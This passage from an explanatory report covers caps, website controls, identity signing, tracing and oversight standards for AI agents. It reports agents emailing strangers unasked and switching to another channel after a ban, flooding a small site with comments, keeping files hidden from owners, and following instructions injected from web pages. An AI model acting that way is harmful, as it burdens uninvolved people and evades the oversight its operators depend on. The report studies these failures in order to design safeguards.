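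On 22 December, Sage asked ten agents to perform as many kind acts as they could by the end of that week, the more wonderful the better. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. A Claude model wrote the daily account in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven, mostly to software developers they had never dealt with. Opus discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals its author's email address, even when the author's profile hides it. The agents checked that each message had left the outbox, but few people replied. By Christmas Day, the tally was 157 acts, and the account includes one confirmed warm response, from a chair-caning business.

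Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received one of the emails that day and posted a furious public response. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct what had happened. Claude Opus had found Pike's address and sent the message about six minutes later. It had emailed two other famous programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, in the preceding half hour.

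The emails went out at a rate of one every fifteen minutes, so a limit of twenty an hour would not have delayed any of them. A cap on new recipients would have helped, but only if it covered the whole week. The agent took four computer sessions to send the email to Pike, so a cap that reset with each session would not have helped. The harness was also a poor place to count recipients, because it carried out only clicks and keystrokes on Gmail's ordinary web page. Sage would have had to count them in the mail accounts.

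Since only welcome acts counted toward the goal, Sage could have set a better limit by letting each agent email five strangers, and more only after one of them had replied warmly. Without any warm replies, ten agents would then have reached at most fifty strangers.

Van Rossum replied to the agents, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, told them that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to discuss it with the whole village. On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and the team added the same instruction to their prompt. The agents complied, but they had already begun preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes later, Binksmith banned those and comments on GitHub too. A cap on one channel can lead an agent to use another, so a cap meant to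 protect people should count everyone the agent contacts across all the channels it can use.

Willison objected that Sage had let agents email strangers "without any human review" and wasted the time of people uninvolved in the experiment. He thought Sage's earlier discussion of factual errors in the emails missed this point. Binksmith answered that agents need contact with the real world if researchers want to see how well they run a shop or organise an event. He believed the emails had wasted very little time, but said the team should probably have changed the prompt when the agents first wrote to charities. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

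Tekofsky makes a fuller case for the project in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, arguing that standard tests measure narrow skills in controlled settings and may not show what agents do with an ambiguous goal or whether they fabricate information when stuck. She presents the village's events as proof that certain behaviours can happen, without claiming to know how often. This is a good reason to give agents vague goals and real tools, but a weak one for letting them email hundreds of strangers, because a few examples are enough to prove that a behaviour exists. Tekofsky also says that the kinds of failure are foreseeable but their severity is hard to predict. This supports using caps, which limit severity even when no one can predict it.

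Sage's first remedy was an unenforced instruction to the model. Willison initially thought that taking away the agents' Google accounts would have been better, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register for another email service, so Sage had to rely partly on instructions. That is true of an experiment whose agents need the whole web, but an operator with a narrower task can restrict the agent's network access, as Brooker recommends.

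Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the rule in force by June 2026. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text through a request tool, and the team approves the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Agents may reply freely to people who wrote to them first. The team added this rule because the agents often overestimated the value of their messages or didn't consider it. The rule addresses the main objection of Pike's defenders, since a person now reviews each approach to a stranger, but it still relies on the agents' cooperation. The team tells them to use the tool and prompts them not to go ahead after a refusal, but Binksmith mentions no technical barrier to sending the message anyway.

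The rule also lets the agents contact other AIs without approval. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Even if no human had to read them, someone runs the site and has to store them. A cap on posts would have protected that person and kept the site usable for the other writers.

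### How common caps are

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and IT systems, proposes giving each level of autonomy its own execution budget, list of permitted tools and duty to reverse changes. Developers do not seem close to doing this. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build agent products at IBM. Each picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and listed the controls against it.

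Only three of the 35 developers described timeouts for agents that exceeded the expected time or budget. One timeout stopped the agent after too many iterations. Another treated a slow tool as unresponsive, which keeps an agent from waiting forever but doesn't limit how much it does. By comparison, 14 developers described checks on whether the agent's actions were correct, nine described access controls, and seven had a person confirm or revise what the agent did.

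The true share that use caps is probably higher than three in 35, because a developer who chose to discuss leaks of customer data had little reason to mention an iteration limit. All the interviewees also worked for one company, most often on customer support, IT or internal corporate services, where an agent seldom needs to write to strangers.

In the interviews, developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, user adoption or regulatory compliance, and 22 of the 35 said that controls added to engineering costs. An agent that runs too long makes the product slow and expensive, so its developer has a commercial reason to cap the run. The developer has much less reason to cap the number of recipients, because the people this protects are usually not customers.

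## How do websites limit agents from their side?

A website's owner can limit agents without relying on their operators to set sensible caps, because every page load, login and order goes through the site's own server, which can slow or refuse it. But the owner can rarely tell from the request alone whether it came from a person, a well-run agent or a runaway one, so a rule meant for one of them often stops the others.

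### Rules an agent can ignore

The mildest tool is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a site. The owner uses it to tell crawlers, programs that load pages automatically, which parts of the site to avoid. Some owners add a crawl delay, a number of seconds to wait between requests. With a ten-second delay, the chess club's agent would wait a total of twenty seconds if it read three pages of a hall's website.

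A robots.txt file cannot block an agent that ignores it. RFC 9309, the internet standard that defines the file, states that its rules are not a form of access control. The standard also omits the crawl delay, a line that asks crawlers to wait between requests, and Google's crawler ignores this line. It is unclear whether robots.txt applies to an agent that loads one page because a person asked for it, since that is closer to browsing than to crawling.

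A server can also refuse excess requests with the 429 code, which works whether or not the agent cooperates. The server may include a waiting time in a Retry-After header, but this has an effect only if the harness obeys it. If the harness retries at once, the server has to do a little work to refuse it again.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a proposal for RateLimit header fields that would warn visitors before they reach a limit. One field describes the policy, such as 100 requests a minute. Another gives the number of requests left and the seconds until the allowance renews. A harness that reads these fields can spread out its remaining requests to stay under the limit. Sites still need the 429 response for harnesses that don't read them.

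### Limits made for people

A site that doesn't require a login usually counts requests by internet address, which may belong to one laptop or to a whole company. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes how a server might allow for this. A server that permits ten requests a second from each visitor might permit a hundred from an address that it infers belongs to a shared network. Even so, one busy agent in its maker's cloud could use up an allowance that many other people's agents share, and an operator who rents fifty addresses gets fifty allowances.

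Counting requests by account avoids the guess, but an agent that uses its owner's account also uses its owner's allowance. The blogger Nate (2026) describes this problem in *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit*. He was using GitHub's connector for agents, which is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. He asked Claude to look through a busy project, and about two minutes later GitHub began refusing requests because the account had reached its limit of 5,000 an hour.

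Using a full allowance in two minutes would take about 42 requests a second, so something else may already have used part of Nate's allowance. But in a bug report that Nate cites, another user's count rose from 2,995 to 4,192 within seconds while an editor extension was using the connector. GitHub's limit protected GitHub in these cases, but the account holders could not use the same allowance for their own work until it renewed.

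Sentry, a service that records software errors, allows each user of its connector 60 requests in 60 seconds. That is enough for a person clicking through error reports. According to a bug report that Nate quotes, three or four automated runs sharing one user's allowance exhaust it within seconds.

A connector to AWS's documentation allowed about one request every fifteen seconds from each address. An MCP client must send an opening message and then request the list of tools, and the second message exceeded the limit. Clients therefore treated the service as down before they had used it. The fault lasted until April 2026.

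Nate writes for Zuplo, which sells gateways that add limits of this kind, and so has a reason to present existing limits as inadequate. The AWS case is still convincing, because a limit that no correct client can satisfy is a mistake. Nate's claim that MCP clients can't back off after a 429 is too strong. The MCP specification doesn't mention that code, but MCP's web version runs over HTTP, which already defines 429 and Retry-After. Client developers could support both without waiting for a new specification.

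### Tests and blocks

A human-verification test, such as a CAPTCHA, requires the visitor to do something that is hard for software. It can stop even a dishonest agent, as long as the agent can't pass. These tests can also stop agents that the site wants to let in. Walmart's checks interrupted shopping sessions by Muse, Meta's personal agent, even though Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners. Walmart said it hadn't intended this, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The property site Zillow also acknowledges that its defences against mass copying sometimes catch agents it permits.

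Read-only access lets an agent see information without changing anything. If the server enforces it, the agent can't place an order or move money with that access. Maynard, a director at the web security vendor Akamai, points out that the agent can still act on what it reads in another system. For example, an agent that can read a bank balance and send email can send the balance to a stranger.

A site can block an agent without the agent's cooperation, but only if it recognises the agent. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic between them and their visitors. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced in July that the company now sorts AI traffic into three groups: crawlers that index pages for search, crawlers that collect training data, and agents acting for a person in real time. Since 15 September, the default settings for sites new to Cloudflare have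 blocked training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, but allowed search crawlers. Cloudflare treats advertisements as a sign that the owner wants human visitors.

That guess is reasonable for a newspaper, which earns little when an agent reads an article for someone. But it is a poor guess for a hall whose website carries a single advertisement for a local caterer, because the owner would welcome the chess club's booking. The owner can change the setting but may never learn that it blocked a customer.

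Akamai's traffic figures suggest that most online shops were only monitoring agents and crawlers before this autumn. Maynard reports that commerce sites received 47.9% of the AI bot traffic on Akamai's network in the second half of 2025. Commerce companies placed more than 90% of their AI bot activity in a monitor-only category and let through about three-quarters of the rest, so they restricted less than about 2.5%. These figures cover only Akamai's customers, not the whole web, and include crawlers as well as agents. Akamai also sells the controls that Maynard recommends to these companies.

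### How an agent can prove its identity

A site can't give agents their own limits unless it can recognise them. Programs already send a name in the User-Agent header, but anyone can copy it. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose an identifier that others can't easily forge. Engineers usually call the scheme Web Bot Auth.

The company that provides the agent makes a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website. When the chess club's agent requests a page from a hall's site, its software uses the private key to sign a short list of facts:

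- the domain name of the hall's site
- the address of the company's key directory
- the signature's creation and expiry times
- an identifier for the key, and a label for the scheme

The request carries the signature and this list in its headers. The hall's server fetches the directory, finds the matching public key and checks the signature. It can save the directory for later requests. If the signature is valid, the hall's owner can use the directory's address to identify the agent and log, slow or block it, much as website owners now use IP addresses.

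At a minimum, the signature covers the domain but not the page, the content of the request, or the method (whether the request reads a page or submits a form). Someone who intercepted a signed request for the hall's price list could therefore reuse the signature for a booking on that site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. For narrower protection, they advise signing the method and page address too, and an agent can also add a digest of the content.

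A valid signature shows only that someone with a key from that directory signed those facts. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless, that a known company runs it, or that its user authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one directory and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A site that gave every new directory a full allowance would let a dishonest operator create as many allowances as it liked. Making all unfamiliar directories share one small allowance would be safer.

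The identifier doesn't distinguish between users. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals, because sites could use them to track people. If a million people use the same company's agent, they all share any limit on the directory, and a few runaway agents could use it up and shut out the rest. A shop would also need to limit each customer's account.

A company whose private key leaks can remove the public key from its directory, but it can't warn sites that have saved a copy. Those sites keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until their copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

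Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. A working group adopted the current version on 1 September 2026, according to the history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The document isn't yet a standard, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which a provider would publish its agent's purpose and expected request rate. A site could then treat much faster traffic as a sign of a fault.

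Adoption is uneven. Maynard says that Muse and a rival agent, Instinct, don't identify themselves. OpenAI's Dots signs requests from its cloud browser but not when it works through the customer's own computer. OpenAI suggests that customers try using their own computer when a website blocks the cloud browser. A site that blocks only signed traffic may therefore still admit Dots through the customer's computer.

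### Amazon, Muse and Comet

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that runs on a separate computer with its own browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person decides how much access the agent gets. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, then blocked the agent on 20 September. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Amazon as saying that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

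Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it uses from secure storage without reading them. Both statements can be true. Hiding a password from the model makes it harder for a malicious web page to extract, but the customer still has to trust Meta's storage. Meta also says that Muse asks before sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent, Sentinel, approves what Muse sends, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon can't observe either safeguard from its side.

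Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping other companies' agents away. It runs its own shopping assistants, including Buy for Me, which buys goods from other brands' websites. Amazon says this tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is the rule it wants Meta to follow. Perplexity, an AI company in a similar dispute with Amazon, argues that Amazon really objects to customers using agents because the agents don't see advertising.

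Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without authorisation. In March 2026 a federal judge found strong evidence for that claim and temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

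The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant on 4 August. According to the court's description, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken into its computers.

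This was the first federal appeals ruling on the question, and it helps users who want to choose their own tools. The court said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF, in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), had supported Perplexity together with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The users' case is strong for ordinary browsing, because people have always used software to read and fill in web pages, and a shop doesn't normally choose its customers' browsers.

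But the ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve any agent, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. The lawsuit can continue in the lower court, though, and shops can still bring claims for breach of their terms of use.

The reasoning may not protect Meta as well as it protects Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts before it. Comet's requests to Amazon come from a browser on the customer's computer, whereas Muse's browser runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. A court could still decide that the customer is using that machine, but this would require a further step in the reasoning.

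### Agents in bank accounts

Banks have more to lose from a mistaken action than shops do. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act in customer accounts. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* quotes his explanation: "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them." The bank lets some agents read balances through approved data services such as Plaid, but not pay bills or transfer money.

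Other banks drew the line in different places, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describe:

| Bank | Rule for outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May read some data through approved services, but may not log in as the customer |
| Citigroup | May read limited data through approved services, but may not log in or make transactions |
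| Charles Schwab | May not move money; the firm is building controlled connections for reading data |
| Bank of America | A human must authorise money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | May act at the customer's risk, under terms effective from 24 November |

The security argument is that an agent with a customer's password looks like the customer. National Law Review notes that the agent has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. If a bank lets a customer transfer $5,000 a day, it would let the agent do the same. Banks recognise some agents, though. Schwab says it stops agents that try to move money 10 to 20 times a week, a figure that excludes any attempts it didn't detect.

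There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios and Reuters reported that some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, but neither confirmed that any customer had lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it had seen no rogue ones in its systems. Banks don't need to wait for losses before restricting transfers, since a transfer can be difficult to reverse. But the current restrictions are precautions, and the banks' record of incidents doesn't show how often agents would cause harm.

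Bank customers have an obvious reason to want an agent with more power. A current account holding $10,000 earns about $10 a year at the typical rate of 0.1%, while accounts elsewhere would pay $330 to $500. An agent could move the money automatically, and by one estimate this would cost banks $47 billion a year if many people did it. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' funds to increase their return, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank evidently considers the task safe enough for software it controls.

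Some banks are also changing who pays for mistakes. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised if the customer gave it access. Wells Fargo's terms do the same for transactions and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. A customer who accepts these terms has to rely on the agent's own limits, including any cap its maker puts on payments.

### Why agents stay anonymous

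Signed identifiers would let sites replace blanket blocks with narrower limits, but agent makers have little reason to sign if sites use the signature to block their agents. For example, if Muse had identified itself to Amazon in September, Amazon could have blocked it sooner. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer.

A site can change that calculation by offering identified agents something that anonymous ones don't get. Maynard suggests letting agents browse a shop's catalogue while checking each purchase for risk. Shopify, which provides checkout software to many online shops, goes further by giving compatible agents a supported way to buy. According to Engadget, the agent can fill in the order and submit it once the buyer confirms, and the buyer handles any login step. A bank could issue an agent its own credential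 with a cap of $200 a day, so the customer no longer has to share a password that gives access to the whole balance.

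## What must an operator be able to see?

A shop or bank sees only what an agent does on its own site. Suppose the chess club's agent loads a hall's web page, follows an instruction hidden there and starts writing to everyone in the secretary's address book. The hall's server records one ordinary page load. The email provider records a burst of messages, but nothing about the page that prompted them. The harness loaded the page and sent the emails, so the secretary needs its records to connect the two.

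If she asks the agent what it has done, the same model writes the answer, and an agent that obeys an attacker's instruction to forward her mail may also obey an instruction to leave this out of its report. Agents sometimes leave things out without an attacker's help too. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, two agents didn't tell their owners about the files they were keeping.

### Eight questions about a running agent

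To supervise an agent, and stop it if necessary, an operator must be able to answer eight questions. Software outside the model can record all eight answers.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Why the agent's own account isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this, and who is responsible for it? | A register that links each agent to a version, an account and a named person | The model knows only the name in its prompt, and someone can copy the prompt |
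| What did someone ask it to do? | The harness's copy of the original request and every later instruction | The model may lose part of a long request, or treat text from a web page as part of it |
| What can it reach? | The list of tools, the permissions on each login and the network rules | The model reads descriptions of its tools, not the permissions behind them |
| What has it done, and to whom? | The trace, checked against the records of the mail server or bank | The model may omit an action or report a failed one as a success |
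| What is it about to do? | Tool calls awaiting a decision, queues and scheduled jobs | A plan doesn't bind the model's next output |
| What allowance is left, and what did the harness refuse? | The limiter's counters and its list of refusals | The model can lose count, and it never sees refusals that the harness handles by retrying |
| Which sub-agents and memories has it created? | The software that starts agents, and the storage where they keep notes | The model may not know what a sub-agent went on to start |
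| Has it stopped? | The machine's running processes, the queues and the login service | Scripts can keep running after the model's last message |

Shared accounts make it hard to tell who did what. If the agent sends mail from the secretary's account, the provider's records may not separate its messages from hers. A separate account for the agent solves this, but only for email. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes an agent that starts in a programmer's editor, calls an MCP server, runs on a build machine and then writes to an online service, perhaps under a different identity each time. The operator can follow such an agent much more easily if every call carries the same run number.

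An operator who sees only a list of permissions can also miss a danger that depends on what the agent has already read. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a login token for the chat service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes risky once the agent has opened a confidential document. To judge the next message, the operator needs to know about both the token and the document.

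Showing a person pending actions is of little use unless the harness holds them long enough for the person to respond. If the harness waits ten minutes before sending each email to a new address, the secretary has time to cancel it. Software can check a pending call without that wait.

An operator needs to be able to see where an agent's saved notes came from. A hidden instruction that gets into those notes can affect a run weeks later, when nobody remembers the web page that contained it. If the harness stores the run and the source page with each note, the operator can find and delete every note that came from that page. Otherwise she may stop a hijacked agent and then restart it with the same instruction still in its notes.

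To confirm that the agent has stopped, the secretary has to check that the harness is no longer calling the model, that no script is running and that no email is still queued. Checking only the model calls would have missed Ash's two background scripts. She should also cancel the agent's login to block any copies of the agent she doesn't know about, although some services accept a cancelled login token until it expires.

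### The record of one email

A trace consists of many small records like the invented one below, which follows OWASP's draft *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* where that draft has a suitable field. The agent is writing to its third hall, and its cap is five.

| Field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 12 January 2027, 10:42:07 to 10:42:08 | When the action happened, and its place in the sequence |
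| Agent | hall-finder, version 3 | Which configuration was running |
| Owner | The club secretary | Who is responsible for it |
| Model | The model's name and provider | Whether a change of model preceded a change in behaviour |
| Session | 0112-A | The run, and through it her original request |
| Turn and step | Turn 9, step 2 | What came just before, here the hall's web page |
| Tool | send_email | The kind of action |
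| Account | The club's mailbox | Whose authority the agent used |
| Inputs | One recipient, no copies, the subject line and a link to the stored text | Whom the message affects |
| Reasoning | "Seats 60 and allows outside catering" | What the model wrote before the call |
| Execution number | 317 | Which result belongs to which request |
| Decision | Allowed under the cap on new recipients | Which rule the harness applied |
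| Result | The mail server accepted the message; no error | Whether the call worked |
| Allowance left | Two new recipients | How much more the agent can do |

OWASP's list doesn't include the owner, account, decision or remaining allowance, so an operator would have to add them. The decision and remaining allowance are among the most useful fields in the record for this report's three controls.

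OWASP's draft puts the request and the result in separate entries with the same execution number, which helps after a crash. If the trace contains a request but no result, the email may already have gone out, and a harness that retries automatically could send it twice. The harness should record the request before it contacts the mail server, because if it recorded only completed actions, a crash just after sending could leave no record of the email.

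A mail server can accept a message that never reaches anyone, so a successful result doesn't prove delivery. Most of the AI Village's emails to charities and journalists, for example, never arrived. When a message bounces, the harness should add the bounce to the trace under the original execution number.

The reasoning field is the least reliable. It can help an operator spot a misunderstanding, for example if the agent wrote that the secretary had asked for a hall in May. But the model's stated reason may not be the real cause of the action. The turn number is better evidence of an injection, because an operator can use it to find the text that the model had just read.

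An agent with command-line access to the secretary's laptop could delete or alter a trace stored there. The harness should therefore send each record straight to a separate machine that accepts new records but not changes to old ones.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

People other than the operator need this information too. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary of a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues, describes three proposed measures for companies that run agents on behalf of users: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

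An agent identifier shows outsiders that they are dealing with an agent. When an agent makes a payment, for instance, the company running it could send the bank a unique ID and information such as whether the agent meets certain security standards. The bank could then refuse the payment or check it more carefully. Signed web requests, described in the previous section, are one way to make an identifier hard to forge. Chan adds that regulators could use combined data from identifiers to measure how much agents do in each part of the economy.

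In real-time monitoring, people or software check an agent's actions as they happen. A company could flag payments above a certain sum for the user to review. Chan thinks monitoring works best when someone can assess a flagged action quickly, particularly if it clearly breaks a written rule. A sixth email under a cap of five is easier to assess than a misleading sentence in an email within the cap. Checking each agent separately can miss harm that arises from a group, such as when two agents keep triggering each other's actions.

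Activity logs let people investigate later, which matters because some harm becomes recognisable only long after it occurs. A charity might complain in June about a false claim that an agent made in March. The logs would show who else received the claim, and the operator could add a rule to the monitor to catch similar messages.

Companies that host agents are well placed to take these measures because they can usually see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. But if the secretary uses a hosted product, the provider may hold a complete trace and show her only a progress bar. She is still the one the hall owners will ring, so the provider should give her the record of her own runs.

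People who run agents on their own hardware can skip all three measures, and anyone planning a fraud has good reason to. Chan suggests that outside services could demand proof, as when a bank accepts only agents with a recognised signature. He acknowledges that services might also shut out agents from companies that aren't on an approved list, leaving users with agents that serve them badly. Such restrictions already exist at several American banks, which let agents read balances only through approved data services.

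### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Chan's three measures don't specify which facts a harness should record or in what format. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to specify both, so that a security team can supervise agents from different makers with the same software. Its first public version, 0.1.0, appeared on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that it had received the project. Under OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, platforms should show "what they are, what they can access, what they did and why", and let operators control agents while they run.

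The standard has three layers, called Instrument, Trace and Inspect. OWASP's documentation for the Agent Observability Standard (AOS), an unfinished draft with the same three layers, explains how they work in the most detail.

**Instrument** provides hooks, points where the harness pauses and requests a decision from other software, called the guardian. Before an email goes out, the harness sends the guardian the tool's name, the recipient, the text and the session number. The guardian can allow, refuse or change the email. The launch announcement, as copied by CIO Influence, lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, moving from planning to execution, storing a memory, running code and starting a sub-agent. Fogel adds that the guardian can also ask about an action or defer it.

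In one example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an agent requests every field of every record in a customer database, and the guardian rewrites the request to return only the IDs and names of 100 customers. In another, the guardian refuses a request for 1,000 images because they would cost more than $50. An operator could enforce an interaction cap in the same way if the guardian counts interactions.

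**Trace** records what passes through the agent. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry divides work into spans, each with a start time, an end time and a set of labelled facts. In OWASP's draft, a span for the whole run contains a span for each turn, which contains spans for individual steps such as a model call or an email. The secretary could open the span for a strange email, go up to its turn and find the web page the agent loaded just before.

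The shared vocabulary isn't settled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status in late 2025, and specified that existing software should keep using the old field names unless its operator chose the new ones. Two agents that both follow OpenTelemetry may therefore use different names for the same fact, and a dashboard that counts their emails has to recognise both names.

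Trace can also send events to a company's security team in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security logs. OWASP's draft classifies these events inconsistently. *AOS tracing with OCSF* files an agent's tool calls under event class 6003, "API Activity", while a sample in the AOS overview puts agent activity in class 3001. An alarm set for only one class would miss events in the other.

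**Inspect** is an inventory of the agent's parts, which OWASP calls an agent bill of materials. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* lists models, tools, memory, knowledge sources, MCP servers and any other agents that the agent has discovered. The harness has to update the inventory whenever one of these appears, disappears or changes its capabilities, because an agent can acquire a tool during a run. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks an agent to analyse a PDF, and the agent finds and adds a tool for the job.

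In another example, software checks a new component against the operator's policy and disables the component if it fails. An agent might use the component before that check finishes, so a safer harness would keep it disabled until it passes. The inventory also relies on accurate descriptions from outside services. If the owner of an MCP server changes what a tool does but keeps the same name, version and description, the inventory stays the same.

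The inventory lists each tool's name, purpose and address. It might show that the chess club's agent has an email tool, but not that the tool's login can also delete messages. The secretary would have to find that out from her email provider.

A product can follow ACS without giving its operator all of this. Fogel explains that a simple deployment may implement only a small mandatory core, since observability and the live inventory are optional. This makes the standard easier to adopt, but a buyer who sees the name on a product still has to ask which parts it includes. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped write the standard and sells software that enforces such rules.

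Much of the work is also unfinished. According to the roadmap in a copy of the project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, version 0.1 covers definitions and requirements, version 1 will add a sample guardian, and version 3 will add a working agent that supports refusals and changes. Of the three formats planned for the inventory, one has a working draft, and OWASP is asking for help with the other two. ACS is a useful checklist for an operator today, but it offers little evidence yet of how well the design works in practice.

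### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials, is in public preview. It is mainly a way to write rules once and apply them to agents built with different software, and it has no equivalent of OWASP's live inventory.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points at which the harness requests a decision. They are the start and end of a session, the arrival of input, the release of output, and the moments before and after each model call and tool call. The decision can be to allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to someone for approval or alter its content. Storing a memory and starting a sub-agent have no points of their own, so a rule can catch them only if they happen through a tool call or another of the eight points.

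The software that makes each decision keeps no record of earlier ones, so the harness must send it a snapshot of everything relevant each time, including previous tool calls and approvals. To enforce a cap of five recipients, the software would need the snapshot to include the addresses that the agent has already written to. If the harness left them out, the software would treat every email as the first.

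Even a complete snapshot can go out of date if the model requests two emails at the same moment. The harness therefore has to reserve a place under the cap for one email before it checks the next, as with permits in a token bucket.

If the decision software has an error, it denies the action. An action that needs approval also fails if no approval system is available. For emails and payments, this is a safer default than the AWS rate limiter's, which lets requests through when the limiter stops working.

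### What today's products disclose

Public information about existing products is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users who had reached a rate limit. For many business products, the documents didn't make clear whether a customer could follow the individual steps of a run.

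These figures cover only what developers publish. A large company may see a full trace under a private contract, but an individual choosing an agent has only the public documents. If those documents don't mention a trace, she can't plan on having one when something goes wrong.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists required log fields only for certain biometric systems, so providers of other systems could comply with records quite different from the one above.

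Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent, reaching a safe state may require more than cutting off its tools. If the agent has cancelled a booking but not yet made the replacement, someone has to know that and make the new booking.

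Both articles mainly bind the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Other articles require the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it. Both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act's list includes recruitment, credit scoring and school admissions, and a separate category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the chess club's agent, even if it wrote to 400 strangers. The Act therefore leaves many agents on the open web without these duties.

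The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The privacy cost

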